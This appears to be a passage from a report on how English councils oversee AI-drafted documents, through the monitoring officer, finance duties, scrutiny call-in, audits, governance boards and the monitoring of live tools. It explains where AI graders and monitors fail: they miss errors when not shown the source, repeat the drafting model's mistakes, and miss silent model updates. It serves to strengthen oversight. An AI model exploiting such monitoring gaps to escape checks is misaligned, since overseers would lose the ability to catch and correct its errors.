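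If the cabinet finishes on a Friday, the suspension normally lasts until the end of Monday. Section 5 of the Act has similar rules for decisions that are not the cabinet's to make, such as planning permissions. A section 5 report normally goes to the full council.

The monitoring officer cannot cancel a decision. The cabinet can consider the officer's report, take no action and explain why. Few cabinets would want to do this, because every councillor would have a written warning from the council's own officer, and someone challenging the decision in court could use it to support their case.

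Formal reports are rare, mainly because a private warning usually works. If the colleague tells her about the 412 replies on the day before the cabinet meets, she can advise members to postpone the item until the officer has corrected the report. If he tells her a week after the vote, she can still suspend the closure while the cabinet reconsiders. Suspending it achieves very little once the users have moved and the building is empty.

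The weakness in this arrangement is that the duty applies only if the decision appears unlawful to her. A decision based on a fluent report with a false summary will not appear unlawful unless somebody tells her about the summary. The duty also covers many of the decisions that officers make about individual people's care, but she will see hardly any of these decisions. Some errors, such as the invented but immaterial quotation from a carer, probably would not trigger the duty even if she knew about them.

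Norwich City Council's statutory officers hold a monthly governance review and can escalate problems, according to its *Annual Governance Statement 2024-25* (2026). The review gives them a regular chance to hear about faulty AI tools, but it could come too late to stop a decision, because cabinet papers come out only five working days before the meeting. Staff who find a serious error in an AI-assisted report should therefore tell the monitoring officer the same day. If they tell only the IT helpdesk, it may well treat the error as a software fault and never check which decisions it affected.

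### The chief finance officer's report

The chief finance officer has a similar duty under sections 114 and 114A of the Local Government Finance Act 1988. She must report if the council or its cabinet has decided, or is about to decide, to spend money unlawfully. She must also report an unlawful course of action that is likely to cause the council a loss. Here too, members must consider the report within 21 days, and the council must not continue with the action in the meantime. Section 114 is better known for the notices that councils issue when their spending is likely to exceed their resources.

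This power would help with some AI errors. Suppose an AI-drafted report states that a government grant for road repairs can also pay for a new car park, but the grant conditions forbid it. Spending the grant on the car park could be unlawful, and finance staff are likely to know the conditions or have them to hand.

The day centre is a harder case for her. Its closure is supposed to save money, so the council might reach the decision unlawfully without any unlawful spending. An estimate of the saving could be wrong by £300,000 without being unlawful. She might notice the error, but would then have to rely on her influence over colleagues, or on the monitoring officer, to stop the decision.

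### Scrutiny and call-in

Councils with a cabinet must also have at least one scrutiny committee, made up of councillors from outside the cabinet. Under the Local Government Act 2000, the committee can "call in" a decision that the cabinet has made but not yet carried out, examine it, and recommend that the cabinet reconsider it. Each council's constitution sets the details, but members commonly have about five working days after the decision is published to request a call-in. A request puts the decision on hold until the committee has dealt with it.

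Call-in can delay a decision, but the cabinet can still confirm it afterwards. It also applies only to executive decisions, so councillors cannot use it against a planning committee's decision that relied on a misleading officer report. They can call in quite minor executive decisions. East Sussex County Council (2026) marked the adoption of its AI policy as open to call-in, although a single cabinet member made the decision and it was not a key decision.

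Scrutiny committees can also get involved earlier. Open Council Network's *Modern Data and AI Council* records that one committee examined an AI programme before the executive considered it on 1 October 2025. Members told the executive to take account of changes in policy or legislation and asked for quarterly progress reports. This is a good way to question a programme, but the committee would learn about a particular false summary only if a quarterly report mentioned it.

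Unlike most other checkers, scrutiny members have a right to see documents. Under the 2012 regulations on access to information, they can ask for copies of documents that the executive holds about a decision it has taken, and should get them within ten clear days, subject to limits on confidential and exempt material. For the day centre, they could ask for the replies, the prompt and the raw AI summary. A member with those papers could count the objections in an evening, rather than having only the report that misled the cabinet.

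Ten days can be longer than the period for requesting a call-in, so members may have to call the decision in first and obtain the documents before the hearing. Opposition councillors have a political reason to do this work. But seats on the committee reflect the parties' strength on the council, and members of the ruling party may be reluctant to embarrass their own cabinet.

### How an auditor would examine AI use

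Internal auditors test whether the council's controls work. They are part of the council but independent of the teams that deliver its services. *Building trust in AI*, from CIPFA, the professional body for public finance, describes their job as testing whether the assurances that leaders receive about AI are credible. The auditors report to an audit committee of councillors, which sometimes includes independent members. Each year the head of internal audit gives an overall opinion, which the council uses in its annual governance statement.

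Oxfordshire County Council's *Annual Report of the Head of Internal Audit* (2026) gives "satisfactory assurance" on the council's whole system of control in 2025/26. That overall opinion is too broad to be much use for judging AI. For example, a resident could not use it to find out whether AI summaries in Oxfordshire were accurate.

Committees that want to ask about AI directly can draw on the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) from the National Audit Office (NAO), which suggests questions under nine themes, including strategy, data, security, pilots and guardrails. The NAO audits central government, not councils, but most of the questions would suit councils too. The guide warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls, and suggests asking whether it is clear how the organisation will decide to stop, scale up or redesign a pilot.

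A council can answer the guide's question "Are there documented principles?" by producing a policy that nobody follows. The guide also includes a question about whether senior leaders "actively assure themselves" that legal and ethical obligations are being met in practice. An audit committee would learn much more by asking this second question and then asking to see the evidence.

Auditors have a more detailed guide, a catalogue of AI risks and expected controls that the National Audit Office (NAO) produced with the national audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. According to the NAO's *AI auditing tool*, the catalogue covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before use, control of changes, and monitoring in live operation, and comes with a tool for collecting evidence. Five of the six offices published an earlier framework on machine learning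 systems in 2020. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* draws on that earlier version and includes questions about which aspects of a system a risk analysis assessed and what the results were. Asking about the results matters because an organisation can carry out a risk analysis and then ignore it.

Applied to a tool for summarising consultation replies, the catalogue's headings might lead an English auditor to ask:

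- **Governance:** Who approved the tool for consultations, and did the approval cover health information?
- **Data:** Can it read scanned handwriting?
- **Evaluation:** What did the council test, and did it set the pass mark beforehand?
- **Change control:** Did anyone repeat the test after the supplier's last update?
- **Live operation:** What errors have staff found since, and what did the council do about them?

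She should then pick some finished reports at random and trace a few claims in each back through the raw output to the source. This shows whether staff follow the controls when nobody is watching, provided they have kept the records.

Audits are much better at finding common weaknesses than individual errors. Suppose a council produces 2,000 AI-assisted reports a year, and officers have kept no raw output for 20% of them. If an auditor picks 25 reports at random, she has only about a 0.4% chance (0.8²⁵) of missing the problem entirely, but she also has only a 1.25% chance (25 ÷ 2,000) of picking the day centre report.

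Auditors can also find AI use that staff would not report. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined 400 AI websites that provincial staff had visited between April and August 2025. A Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them, about 60%, as unsafe. Only 3% of staff had completed the government's voluntary training on responsible AI use. An English council's auditor could examine its web traffic in the same way, which would give better evidence of unapproved use than a staff survey.

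### What Brent's internal audit found

Brent Council, in north-west London, has published an unusually full account of an internal audit of AI. According to its *AI Strategic Risk Register*, the council's auditors began the review in early 2025 because they were concerned that staff were adopting AI faster than the council could govern it. The accountancy firm PwC, a partner of the internal audit team, did the work. The review ended in October 2025 with a rating of "Limited Assurance".

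PwC found that Brent needed a council-wide AI strategy, stronger governance, and training on risks such as bias and data security. It also found that the council needed to include AI risks in its risk registers, and that the council's guidance on buying technology did not cover issues like testing for bias or leaving a contract. Brent accepted all the recommendations and set a deadline of 31 July 2026 for completing them.

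By February 2026 Brent council had many controls on AI, some of which it had introduced in response to the audit. Every AI project needs a data protection assessment and an AI impact assessment, and the council has a nine-stage approval process. Four boards have some responsibility for AI, including one for data ethics. The council recently blocked unauthorised AI tools and now monitors staff for further use of them. The committee's papers do not date most of these controls, so councillors could not tell which ones PwC had been able to examine.

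Brent rated itself at level 1–2 on a five-level scale of AI maturity, with a target of level 3–4 by 2027. Its risk register lists a score of 12 for AI (an impact of 4 multiplied by a likelihood of 3) and a target of 6. An officer told councillors that the score reflected the inherent risk, which normally means the risk before any controls. But the register lists 12 as the current score and includes controls already in place, so a councillor could reasonably have left the meeting unsure how much those controls had reduced the risk.

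The audit committee questioned officers about this at its meeting on 3 February 2026. Brent Council's published minutes show that members asked sensible questions but did not always get full answers. When they asked whether any automation had led to bad outcomes, officers described how they test and monitor the software and withdraw it if it fails. The minutes don't record how many errors there had been or give an example of one. When members asked about training, officers said that 93.18% of staff had completed the annual course on data protection, although PwC had recommended training on AI.

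The committee also heard about the audit from the people whose work had been audited. The head of digital transformation wrote the report to the committee, and the published papers include his summary of PwC's findings but not PwC's own report. His report lists no background papers, although PwC's would seem to qualify as one unless the council had already published it or it contained exempt information. This is less worrying because a senior officer responsible for assurance attended and could have corrected a misleading summary, but an audit committee should still ask to see what the auditor wrote.

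None of the findings reported to the committee concerned the accuracy of an AI-assisted document. Brent recognises hallucination as a strategic risk that could lead to poor decisions and legal exposure, and relies on human reviewers to catch it. The audit gave councillors useful evidence about how the council governs AI, but they still did not know how often reviewers catch hallucinations.

### AI governance boards

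Norfolk County Council's AI governance board has become something of a model for other councils. It meets monthly and has members from across the authority, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Frary, the council's head of ICT. Norfolk requires a "human in the loop" for all decisions affecting citizens, and a committee of councillors agreed the council's approach to AI and regularly reviews it. Socitm's *Sample terms of reference for an Artificial Intelligence Governance Board* (2025) is a template based on Norfolk's document and covers matters such as the board's membership, scope and quorum.

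Suffolk County Council's *SCC AI Policy* makes the council's digital governance board responsible for monitoring compliance with the policy and allows the board to examine how staff use Copilot. Nottinghamshire planned three bodies, according to West Bridgford Wire's *New governance model proposed as Nottinghamshire council expands AI use*: a board for strategy and ethics, a steering group to match projects to the council's priorities, and a centre of excellence to provide technical assurance. Major Cities of Europe's *AI governance in the local public sector* (2025) cites research in which over 75% of councils had no AI policy, though that share has probably fallen.

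A board like these gets its authority from the council's own rules and can refuse a tool or set conditions on its use, so it is the internal check best placed to keep an unsuitable summary tool out of consultations. However, it would not see the day centre report, and monthly meetings are too slow to correct such a report. If the same board also promotes AI, its members may not want to suspend a project they have championed.

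When a board suspends a tool, it should tell the monitoring officer the same day and list the reports that relied on it. Otherwise the council may stop using a faulty tool but carry on with the decisions it affected.

### Who has time to check?

AI speeds up drafting much more than it speeds up clearance. Suppose a small legal team has 60 hours a month to clear 40 reports, or 90 minutes for each. If AI helps officers produce 60 reports, the team will have only an hour for each, and the reports may also be longer. The NAO notes more generally that speeding up one step does not automatically improve overall output when the work still needs approvals or human judgement.

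Residents also use AI, and the NAO warns public bodies to expect more submissions, including repetitive and poor-quality ones. If a consultation that used to attract 400 replies attracted 4,000, the officer might rely more on an AI summary and would find it harder to check.

Section 5 of the 1989 Act requires the council to give the monitoring officer the staff and other resources that she herself considers sufficient for her duties. She could argue that this now includes someone who can test AI outputs, though a council short of money may be slow to agree.

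Auditors are scarce as well. A review of East Sussex County Council's internal audit service refers to national difficulties in recruiting and keeping good internal auditors. The LGA has told councillors that their own assurance matters more than ever because of the "continuing crisis in local audit", according to Local Government Lawyer's *LGA releases guidance on how councillors can bolster assurance and corporate governance*. That crisis concerns the outside firms that audit councils' accounts, so councils cannot count on them to make up for weak internal checks.

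In its January 2025 response to the government's AI action plan, the LGA said the UK had a "supply gap" of AI auditors. According to UKAuthority, it complained that councils often do the assurance themselves and put the same questions to the same suppliers. The LGA wanted third-party verification to be mandatory. It suggested that organisations led by local government, together with the government's buying agency, Crown Commercial Service, could check products for the councils that buy through their contracts.

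### A central service or local responsibility?

The main argument for a central service is that it would avoid duplicated work. If 100 councils each spend 15 days testing the same summary tool, they use 1,500 days in total. A central team could spend 100 days on a much more thorough test, and each council could add two days to test its own cases, for a total of 300. The team could also employ specialists that a district council could not afford. It would have more power over suppliers, because a company can ignore one small council's questions more easily than a threat to its access to a national contract.

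But the service would need that power in practice. New York City required employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers that had completed and published an audit under the law. The law did not require employers to stop using a biased tool, and its narrow definitions made it easy to avoid. The LGA's proposal would avoid part of this problem if councils could buy only products that had passed, but somebody would still have to set the standard for passing and keep testing new versions.

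The case for local responsibility is partly legal. After *Bridges*, a council cannot hand its equality duty to a supplier, and buying a nationally certified product would not transfer the duty either. The case is also practical, since a central team can test whether a tool reads typed replies correctly but cannot know that 31 people answering a particular consultation will write by hand. And if a single national test missed a fault, every council relying on that test could be affected.

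The two approaches fit together reasonably well if the central service tests products and each council remains responsible for how it uses them. The LGA proposed coordinated checks on products, which would not change the monitoring officer's duty. The service would also have to warn councils when it found a fault in a tool they already used. If a tool had left out scanned letters without warning, for example, each monitoring officer would need to find out which consultations had included such letters, and which of the resulting decisions there was still time to suspend.

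## What can monitoring of a tool in use detect?

Monitoring can reveal that a tool often makes a certain kind of error, that it has changed, or that it works worse for some residents than for others. It is a poor way to find a single false sentence in one report, and it cannot find problems in text that isn't logged.

### From a log to a decision

Monitoring usually starts with software that logs each output. People then grade a sample against a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. An AI grader, a language model that scores another AI system's outputs, grades the same sample, and the council compares the two sets of scores. If the scores are close enough, the AI grader scores the remaining outputs. The council acts on the results by correcting documents, changing the tool or withdrawing it.

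Central government already does roughly this with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the government's published guidance. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes AI graders, experts who read the conversation logs, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review. The chatbot's accuracy score has risen from 76% to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (Government Digital Service, 2026).

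Few councils have a data science team like that one, and monitoring methods are still immature even for organisations that do. The US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with officials from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often had no reliable correct answers to compare live outputs with. A council has the same problem with a new consultation, because nobody knows what an accurate summary would contain until somebody has read the replies.

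### What Westminster built

Westminster City Council has published probably the most detailed English example. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a database design that lets a council keep evaluation results from different suppliers' tools in one place.

In the design's linked tables, each AI system has one or more channels, such as an HR assistant or a website chatbot. Channels contain conversations, which contain messages. Each message links to the model that produced it, the model's settings and the prompt template. Each evaluation links to a message or conversation, the person or AI grader who made it, and the rubric they used. A manager can therefore check whether grades from human graders fell in the month after the council changed the model, which is very hard to work out when each supplier keeps its own logs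 in its own format.

Knights and colleagues tried the approach on four tools:

| Tool | Stage | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR policy assistant | Set test questions | One expert, who also chose the questions | 107 of 121 answers approved (88.4%) |
| Contract management assistant | Set test questions | One expert | All 10 answers approved |
| Website assistant | Staff testing before release | Two people and an AI grader on 118 conversations, then the AI grader alone on 865 | Above the council's baselines on every measure in the larger set |
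| Theme detection in a satisfaction survey | Comparison of eight models on a year's responses | An earlier analysis by one member of staff | 86.5% accuracy for the chosen model, but an F1 score of 38.0% for themes that were present |

The first three of these tested tools before release, and the fourth helped the council choose a model it might use every year, so none of them monitored live use. They are good evidence that a council can collect and compare grades in this way, but weaker evidence of what the council would catch once thousands of residents were using a tool.

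The approval rate for HR answers was significantly above the 80% target the council had set beforehand. The breakdown by topic was useful because it showed that six topics had perfect scores while professional development had only 71%. But an approval rate does not distinguish a clumsy answer from one that tells an employee the wrong amount of sick pay.

The team also used software to measure how similar each of the contract assistant's answers was to the relevant policy. Similarity is weak evidence of accuracy, since "the council must give notice" and "the council need not give notice" are very similar sentences that contradict each other.

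The website assistant is the best example of using an AI grader to extend people's grading. Scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, showed no detectable overall difference from people's on six of seven measures, but it graded conciseness much more harshly. It then graded all 865 conversations and rated 98.6% as free of risky or harmful content from the assistant.

This comparison tested whether the AI grader was stricter or more lenient than people overall, but a grader can be as strict as people overall and still flag the wrong conversations. If people flag three of the 118 conversations as unsafe and the AI grader flags three different ones, the totals match even though the grader missed all three unsafe conversations. A council should therefore also count how many faults the AI grader found out of those that people found.

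The 118 conversations may not have been typical either. The AI grader scored conciseness significantly below the baseline in that sample but significantly above it in the full set, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing the comparison sample at random from live outputs would reduce this risk.

### Why 86.5% accuracy can hide a missed objection

In the survey test, each model decided whether each of 23 themes was present in each of 721 responses, a total of 16,583 yes-or-no decisions. Most themes were absent from most responses, so a model could score well by nearly always answering "absent". The council's preferred model, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of 91.6% for absent themes but only 38.0% for themes that were present.

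F1 combines recall and precision, so a tool that misses real cases can score the same as one that raises false alarms. Suppose a council receives 1,000 consultation replies, of which 50 argue that the proposal is unlawful. Three invented tools look for them:

| Tool | Objections found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 of 50 | 99 | 88.6% | 38% |
| B | 12 of 50 | 1 | 96.1% | 38% |
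| C, which never flags anything | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |

The most accurate tool misses 38 of the 50 objections, and tool C is more accurate than tool A but finds none of them. Tools A and B have the same F1 score, but A is much safer for this job. An officer can read A's 134 flagged replies in an afternoon and discard the false alarms, but nobody will see the objections that B missed.

Westminster's chosen model was probably more like tool A. Knights and colleagues found that the larger models, which appear to include GPT-4o-mini, detected between 68.5% and 82.5% of the themes that were present but raised many false alarms. When these models reported that a theme was absent, they were right more than 98.6% of the time. That figure does not show that they rarely miss themes, because tool A's "absent" verdicts are right 98.3% of the time and it still misses 15 of the 50 objections.

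Knights and colleagues suggest using the software to propose themes for an analyst to review, so that she doesn't have to consider all 23 themes for every response. This seems sensible for a survey about repairs, where a missed complaint rarely changes the overall findings. But in a statutory consultation a single missed objection could matter, so the council should set a minimum recall for legal objections and alternative proposals, and test each separately.

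### What would a rubric for legal correctness contain?

The criteria that Westminster published for its website assistant cover fluency, relevance, toxicity, conciseness, safety and whether the assistant refused to answer. These are reasonable criteria for a chatbot, but the day centre summary could meet them all despite its false claim about "a minority", because it was fluent, relevant, polite and short, it contained nothing dangerous, and the tool had not refused the task.

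GOV.UK Chat's criteria are closer to what a council report needs because they include factual accuracy and completeness. Westminster's database could also include such criteria, since it has fields for the correct answer and the passages an answer should be based on.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter way to score answers. Practising US lawyers wrote 413 legal questions, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria that a correct answer must meet. An answer passes only if it meets all of them and its cited sources check out. The best AI system tested earned 85.4% of the available marks but got only 42.9% of the questions completely right. Newer models may do better, but a council that averaged scores across its criteria could still give a high score to a report with one fatal legal mistake.

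Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time to prepare and review. No council could afford that for every report, but its lawyers could write one rubric for each common type, such as service closures or housing allocations, and add a few criteria for unusual cases. For the day centre, it might look like this:

| Criterion | What the grader must see | Could an AI grader judge it? |
|---|---|---|
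| Every cited law, case and policy exists, is current and supports the claim | The sources, as they stood on the date of the report | Mostly, with a lawyer checking doubtful results |
| The report correctly states what the council still owes each user | The Care Act and a lawyer's model answer | Probably |
| Every statement about the replies matches the replies | All 412 replies | Often, for the readable ones |
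| The report includes every alternative proposal | All 412 replies | Partly, so a person should search as well |
| The report describes the likely effects on disabled people | The equality assessment and the users' replies | It could check that the effects appear, but less reliably how well the report analyses them |
| The officer exercised independent judgement | Her notes, edits and rejected suggestions | No |

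A report should fail if it misses any one of these. The last criterion does not belong in an automated score.

### Can an AI grader recognise a legal mistake?

AI graders can do well when experts have written down exactly what to look for. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, three lawyers and three AI graders marked the same 341 criteria. The AI graders agreed with the majority of lawyers on 86.5% to 87.4% of the criteria, while the lawyers agreed with one another on 83.4%.

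A council should look at wrong passes separately from wrong fails, because a faulty report that passes will get no further attention. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all the criteria. The lawyers had failed about 32% of them, so GPT-5.4 passed roughly one in six of the criteria that should have failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed about one in 11. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its two kinds of error were more balanced, which suits a league table of AI systems. A council screening for unlawful content would have good reason to prefer Gemini, even though it wrongly failed more criteria.

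*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement on questions about statutes. Its AI grader had the official answers and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It passed only about 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong, and most of its mistakes came from grading too harshly.

AI graders do worse when they have to judge the quality of legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three law students and three AI graders to assess AI-written analyses of free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI graders nearly always agreed with the students on whether a step in the reasoning was present. But they agreed with one another much more than with the students on how thorough the steps were, and their thoroughness scores had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average scores.

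The correlation may be weak partly because the students gave most of the analyses high marks, which left little variation to measure. Still, a council that found three AI graders agreed with each other would learn little about whether they were right.

AI graders may also find AI-written text harder to mark than text written by people. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, found that an AI grader passed a statistical test for replacing an expert on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by AI. The result is tentative because the panel of reviewers was small, but it suggests that a council should compare AI graders with human graders on the AI drafts it intends to monitor, rather than on old reports written by officers.

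### What the grader needs to see

A grader shown only a summary is unlikely to notice that the summary contradicts its source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a person asking an AI assistant the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had found did not give the cost, although one of them did. Without the passages, an AI grader checked this cautious answer three times and found nothing wrong. It flagged the mistake once it could read them.

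Researchers at a company called Hosho compared three graders with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the source than the cheapest did with it.

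A correct summary was a poor substitute for the source. Giving the grader a correct summary alongside a news article removed most of the improvement in precision from the article, perhaps because the grader treated acceptable differences from the summary as errors. A council should therefore give its grader the consultation replies instead of an earlier summary that an officer approved.

In another test, graders kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. This could save a lot of money when checking the claims in a summary, but it would be dangerous when checking for omissions, because the software chose the passages closest to the summary's content. The charity's offer to run the day centre would probably be in the 89% that graders didn't see.

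Some suppliers sell tools that check and rewrite their own drafts. Kumar and colleagues found that an AI system did worse at question answering after revising its answers on the advice of a grader that had no access to the source. Before paying for this feature, a council should ask what material the checking model has access to.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI graders tend to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference answer they are given. A grader trained mostly on older legal writing might therefore fail a report that correctly applies the 2026 rules on automated decisions, and pass one that applies the old Article 22. Lawyers should include reports affected by recent changes in the law in the comparison sample and check how the grader handles them.

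### When the tool and its grader make the same mistake

If the same model writes and grades a summary, a misunderstanding that causes an error may also make the model miss that error when grading. Using another company's model only partly solves this, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 cases in which a specialised grading model made a mistake on a test about health. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

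Taking a vote among the three language models does not solve this. In 84 cases where another specialised grader was confidently wrong, the models' middle verdict was the same wrong answer 73 times.

In Westminster's survey test, the models' F1 scores for present themes rose to between 0.67 and 0.78 when the team counted a theme as present only if at least three of five models had found it. The models may have found themes that the human analyst missed, which is quite possible over 16,583 decisions, or they may have shared a tendency to see themes that were not there. Somebody has to reread the disputed responses to find out.

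People need to keep grading a random sample of outputs for as long as the AI grader is in use, including outputs it passed. If they read only the outputs it flagged, they will not find the problems it missed.

### How many faulty reports would a sample find?

Suppose a council produces 2,000 AI-assisted reports a year and 20 of them contain a serious error. A reviewer picks 100 at random and checks each one against its sources. She has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). On average she will pick one, and nobody will examine the other 19.

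| Reports sampled | Chance of picking at least one faulty report | Faulty reports never examined, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 19 |
| 200 | 88% | 18 |
| 300 | 96% | 17 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |

She may also pick a faulty report and miss the error. If she notices 70% of the errors in the reports she checks, her chance of finding at least one in 100 reports falls to about 51%.

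A random sample is still the best way to estimate how common errors are, though the estimate will be rough. Finding one faulty report in a sample of 100 is compatible with a total of about four to 109 faulty reports in the whole year.

Targeted sampling finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose 200 of the reports concern service closures or cuts to care, and these contain 12 of the 20 serious errors. If the reviewer reads 80 of them and 20 of the other 1,800, her sample will include about five faulty reports on average, compared with one if she chose all 100 at random. She could also target reports that relied on interpreters or scanned handwriting, teams new to the tool, and the first weeks after an update. She should keep some random checks, because the council may be wrong about where the errors are. She must not report five errors in 100 as a 5% error rate for the whole council,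 since she looked where errors were likely.

An AI grader can help her choose which reports to read. If it flagged 17 of the 20 faulty reports and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, which is similar to GPT-5.4's performance on individual criteria in the US legal test, it would flag 215 reports in total. People reading those could find up to 17 faulty reports, whereas 215 chosen at random would contain about two. Real reports are longer and messier than test answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller, but it could still be large.

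The same grader would produce very inaccurate statistics, flagging 10.75% of the council's reports as faulty when the true figure was 1%. Analysts can correct for false alarms, but if they assumed a false-alarm rate of 9% when it was actually 10%, they would estimate 46 faulty reports instead of 20. AI graders are therefore more useful for directing people to suspicious reports than for producing a score on a dashboard.

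### Detecting change

A supplier may change its model without the council noticing, and small monthly samples are bad at revealing the effect. Suppose the council checks 100 outputs a month and raises an alarm if it finds two or more serious errors. If serious errors normally occur in 1% of outputs, it would raise a false alarm in about 26% of months. If the rate doubled to 2%, it would raise no alarm in about 40% of months. If the rate jumped to 10%, it would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first month.

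Rerunning the council's reference set is a quicker way to detect a change in the model. The council could run 30 of the cases automatically every week and ask someone to check the results if more answers change than normal variation would explain. It also has to record the version each time. As *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* points out, without version control a team cannot reproduce a problem or track quality over time.

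The AI grader can change too. If scores fall in March, the council should have the grader mark some of January's outputs again. If they now score lower than they did the first time, the grader has probably changed and the tool may be fine.

Simple counts often reveal changes in what residents send in, which a fixed reference set will not. In the day centre consultation, a program that compared the number of replies received (412) with the number the tool could read (381) would have exposed the loss at once, without an AI grader or a rubric. Councils could also track the average length of summaries, how often the tool labels a reply "other", and how many drafts officers file without editing. A rise in unedited drafts could mean either that the tool has improved or that officers have stopped reading the drafts, so somebody would have to check a few.

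Staff complaints are useful but unreliable as a measure. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

### What never reaches the log

Monitoring covers only the tools the council has connected to it, so it misses staff use of chatbots on personal accounts or devices. Rao and colleagues report that this can happen even where staff have access to approved AI tools.

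Even for approved tools, the log normally ends when the officer copies the output, so a grader that checks only the log will miss any error the officer adds later. Reviewers should therefore sample finished reports and case notes as well, whether or not anyone has declared AI use. This sampling is one of the few ways to find errors from unapproved tools, although the reviewer may not be able to tell where an error came from.

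Logs from different systems can be hard to link. For a care assessment, the transcript may be with a supplier, the draft note in office software and the final note in the case system. Westminster's database could link these records, but only if the council can export them and has a lawful reason to let reviewers read such private material.

### When should a council correct or suspend?

Monitoring is useful only if people know how to respond to a bad result. Participants told NIST that the plan for dealing with an anomaly was often unclear. The Australian government's *Statement 38* requires agencies to make sure the people operating an AI system understand when, why and how to intervene.

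CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a UK example, sorts AI services into four risk tiers and gives specific figures. It comes from a site named after the government's former Central Digital and Data Office. The page that links to it, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, says that its contents are work in progress and that it is not an official GOV.UK page, so councils should treat the figures as a draft to borrow from.

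| Tier | Example of use | Minimum accuracy | Maximum rate of unsupported claims | Maximum accuracy gap between protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Searching non-personal content | 70% | 10% | 15 percentage points |
| 2, medium | Meeting summaries that affect decisions | 85% | 5% | 10 points |
| 3, high | Prioritising cases | 92% | 2% | 5 points |
| 4, critical | Statutory functions, vulnerable people | 95% | 1% | 3 points |

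A service that falls below its minimum standard must pause. A rule against "silent updates" also requires the organisation to record every change to the model. When a supplier makes the change, the service should normally pause until somebody has retested it. In the top tier, the service must stop until the senior person responsible signs it off.

These floors are useful for deciding whether a tool is good enough in general, but they cannot protect an individual resident. If each of the 20 faulty reports contained one unsupported claim, they would make up 1% of the council's 2,000 reports, which is within the limit for the top tier. A tool that scores just above a floor may also have a true rate below it. Westminster's HR assistant scored 88.4%, above the tier 2 minimum of 85%, but its true approval rate could plausibly have been as low as 82%.

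A council therefore needs triggers for single serious faults as well as for averages, and should agree them before the tool goes live:

| What monitoring finds | What to do about the documents | What to do about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| One false statement that could affect someone's care or a pending decision | Correct it the same day and tell the decision-maker and the monitoring officer | Check other outputs from the same version and of the same type |
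| The same serious fault in a second document | Search for every document that could contain it | Suspend that use until someone finds the cause |
| The tool has skipped some of its input without warning | Redo the analysis from the original material | Suspend that use at once |
| The supplier has changed the model | Check recent high-stakes outputs | Pause high-stakes uses until the reference set gives acceptable results |
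| Results for one group get worse in two successive checks | Review that group's recent records | Stop using the tool for that group, and offer an equally good service without it |
| The AI grader misses more of the faults that people find than the council had agreed to accept | Have people regrade a sample of what it passed | Stop relying on the grader; the tool itself may still be sound |
| Nobody has done the human checks for two months | Start with the high-stakes documents | Suspend high-stakes uses until the checks resume |

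The last trigger covers monitoring that lapses without anyone deciding to end it. A dashboard can keep showing green for months after the people meant to check it have moved to other work.

One named officer, with a deputy, should be able to suspend a tool the same day without waiting for a monthly board meeting. The suspension should normally cover only the affected use. For example, if the tool misreads handwriting, staff can still use it to tidy minutes. Before the tool returns, somebody should identify the cause of the fault, add to the reference set the case that revealed it, and rerun the whole set. For the first few weeks after the tool returns, people should check every high-stakes output against its source.

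## What can be put right after the decision is made?

A council's decision stands until the council changes it or a court sets it aside, even if the report behind it was wrong. Suppose the cabinet voted on 3 March to close the day centre, and on 3 July a colleague of the report's author reads all 412 consultation replies for the first time. He finds the false claim about "a minority", the missing offer from the charity and the 31 lost letters. He can correct the file that afternoon, but reopening the decision is harder, and after four months some ways of doing so are no longer available.

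| Route | Who can start it | Time limit | What it covers | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the council | Anyone can ask, but the council chooses | None in general | Anything, including whether closure is a good idea | A new decision |
| Complaint to the council | The person affected, or someone acting for them | Normally 12 months in adult social care | How the council treated that person | An apology, a corrected record or a new assessment |
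| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | Someone who claims to have suffered injustice, or their representative | 12 months from when they knew of the matter, though the ombudsman can waive this | Fault in how the council acted or decided | Recommendations, which the council can refuse |
| Information Commission | The person whose data it is | No fixed limit in statute | How the council handled personal data | An order to correct data or change practice, or a fine |
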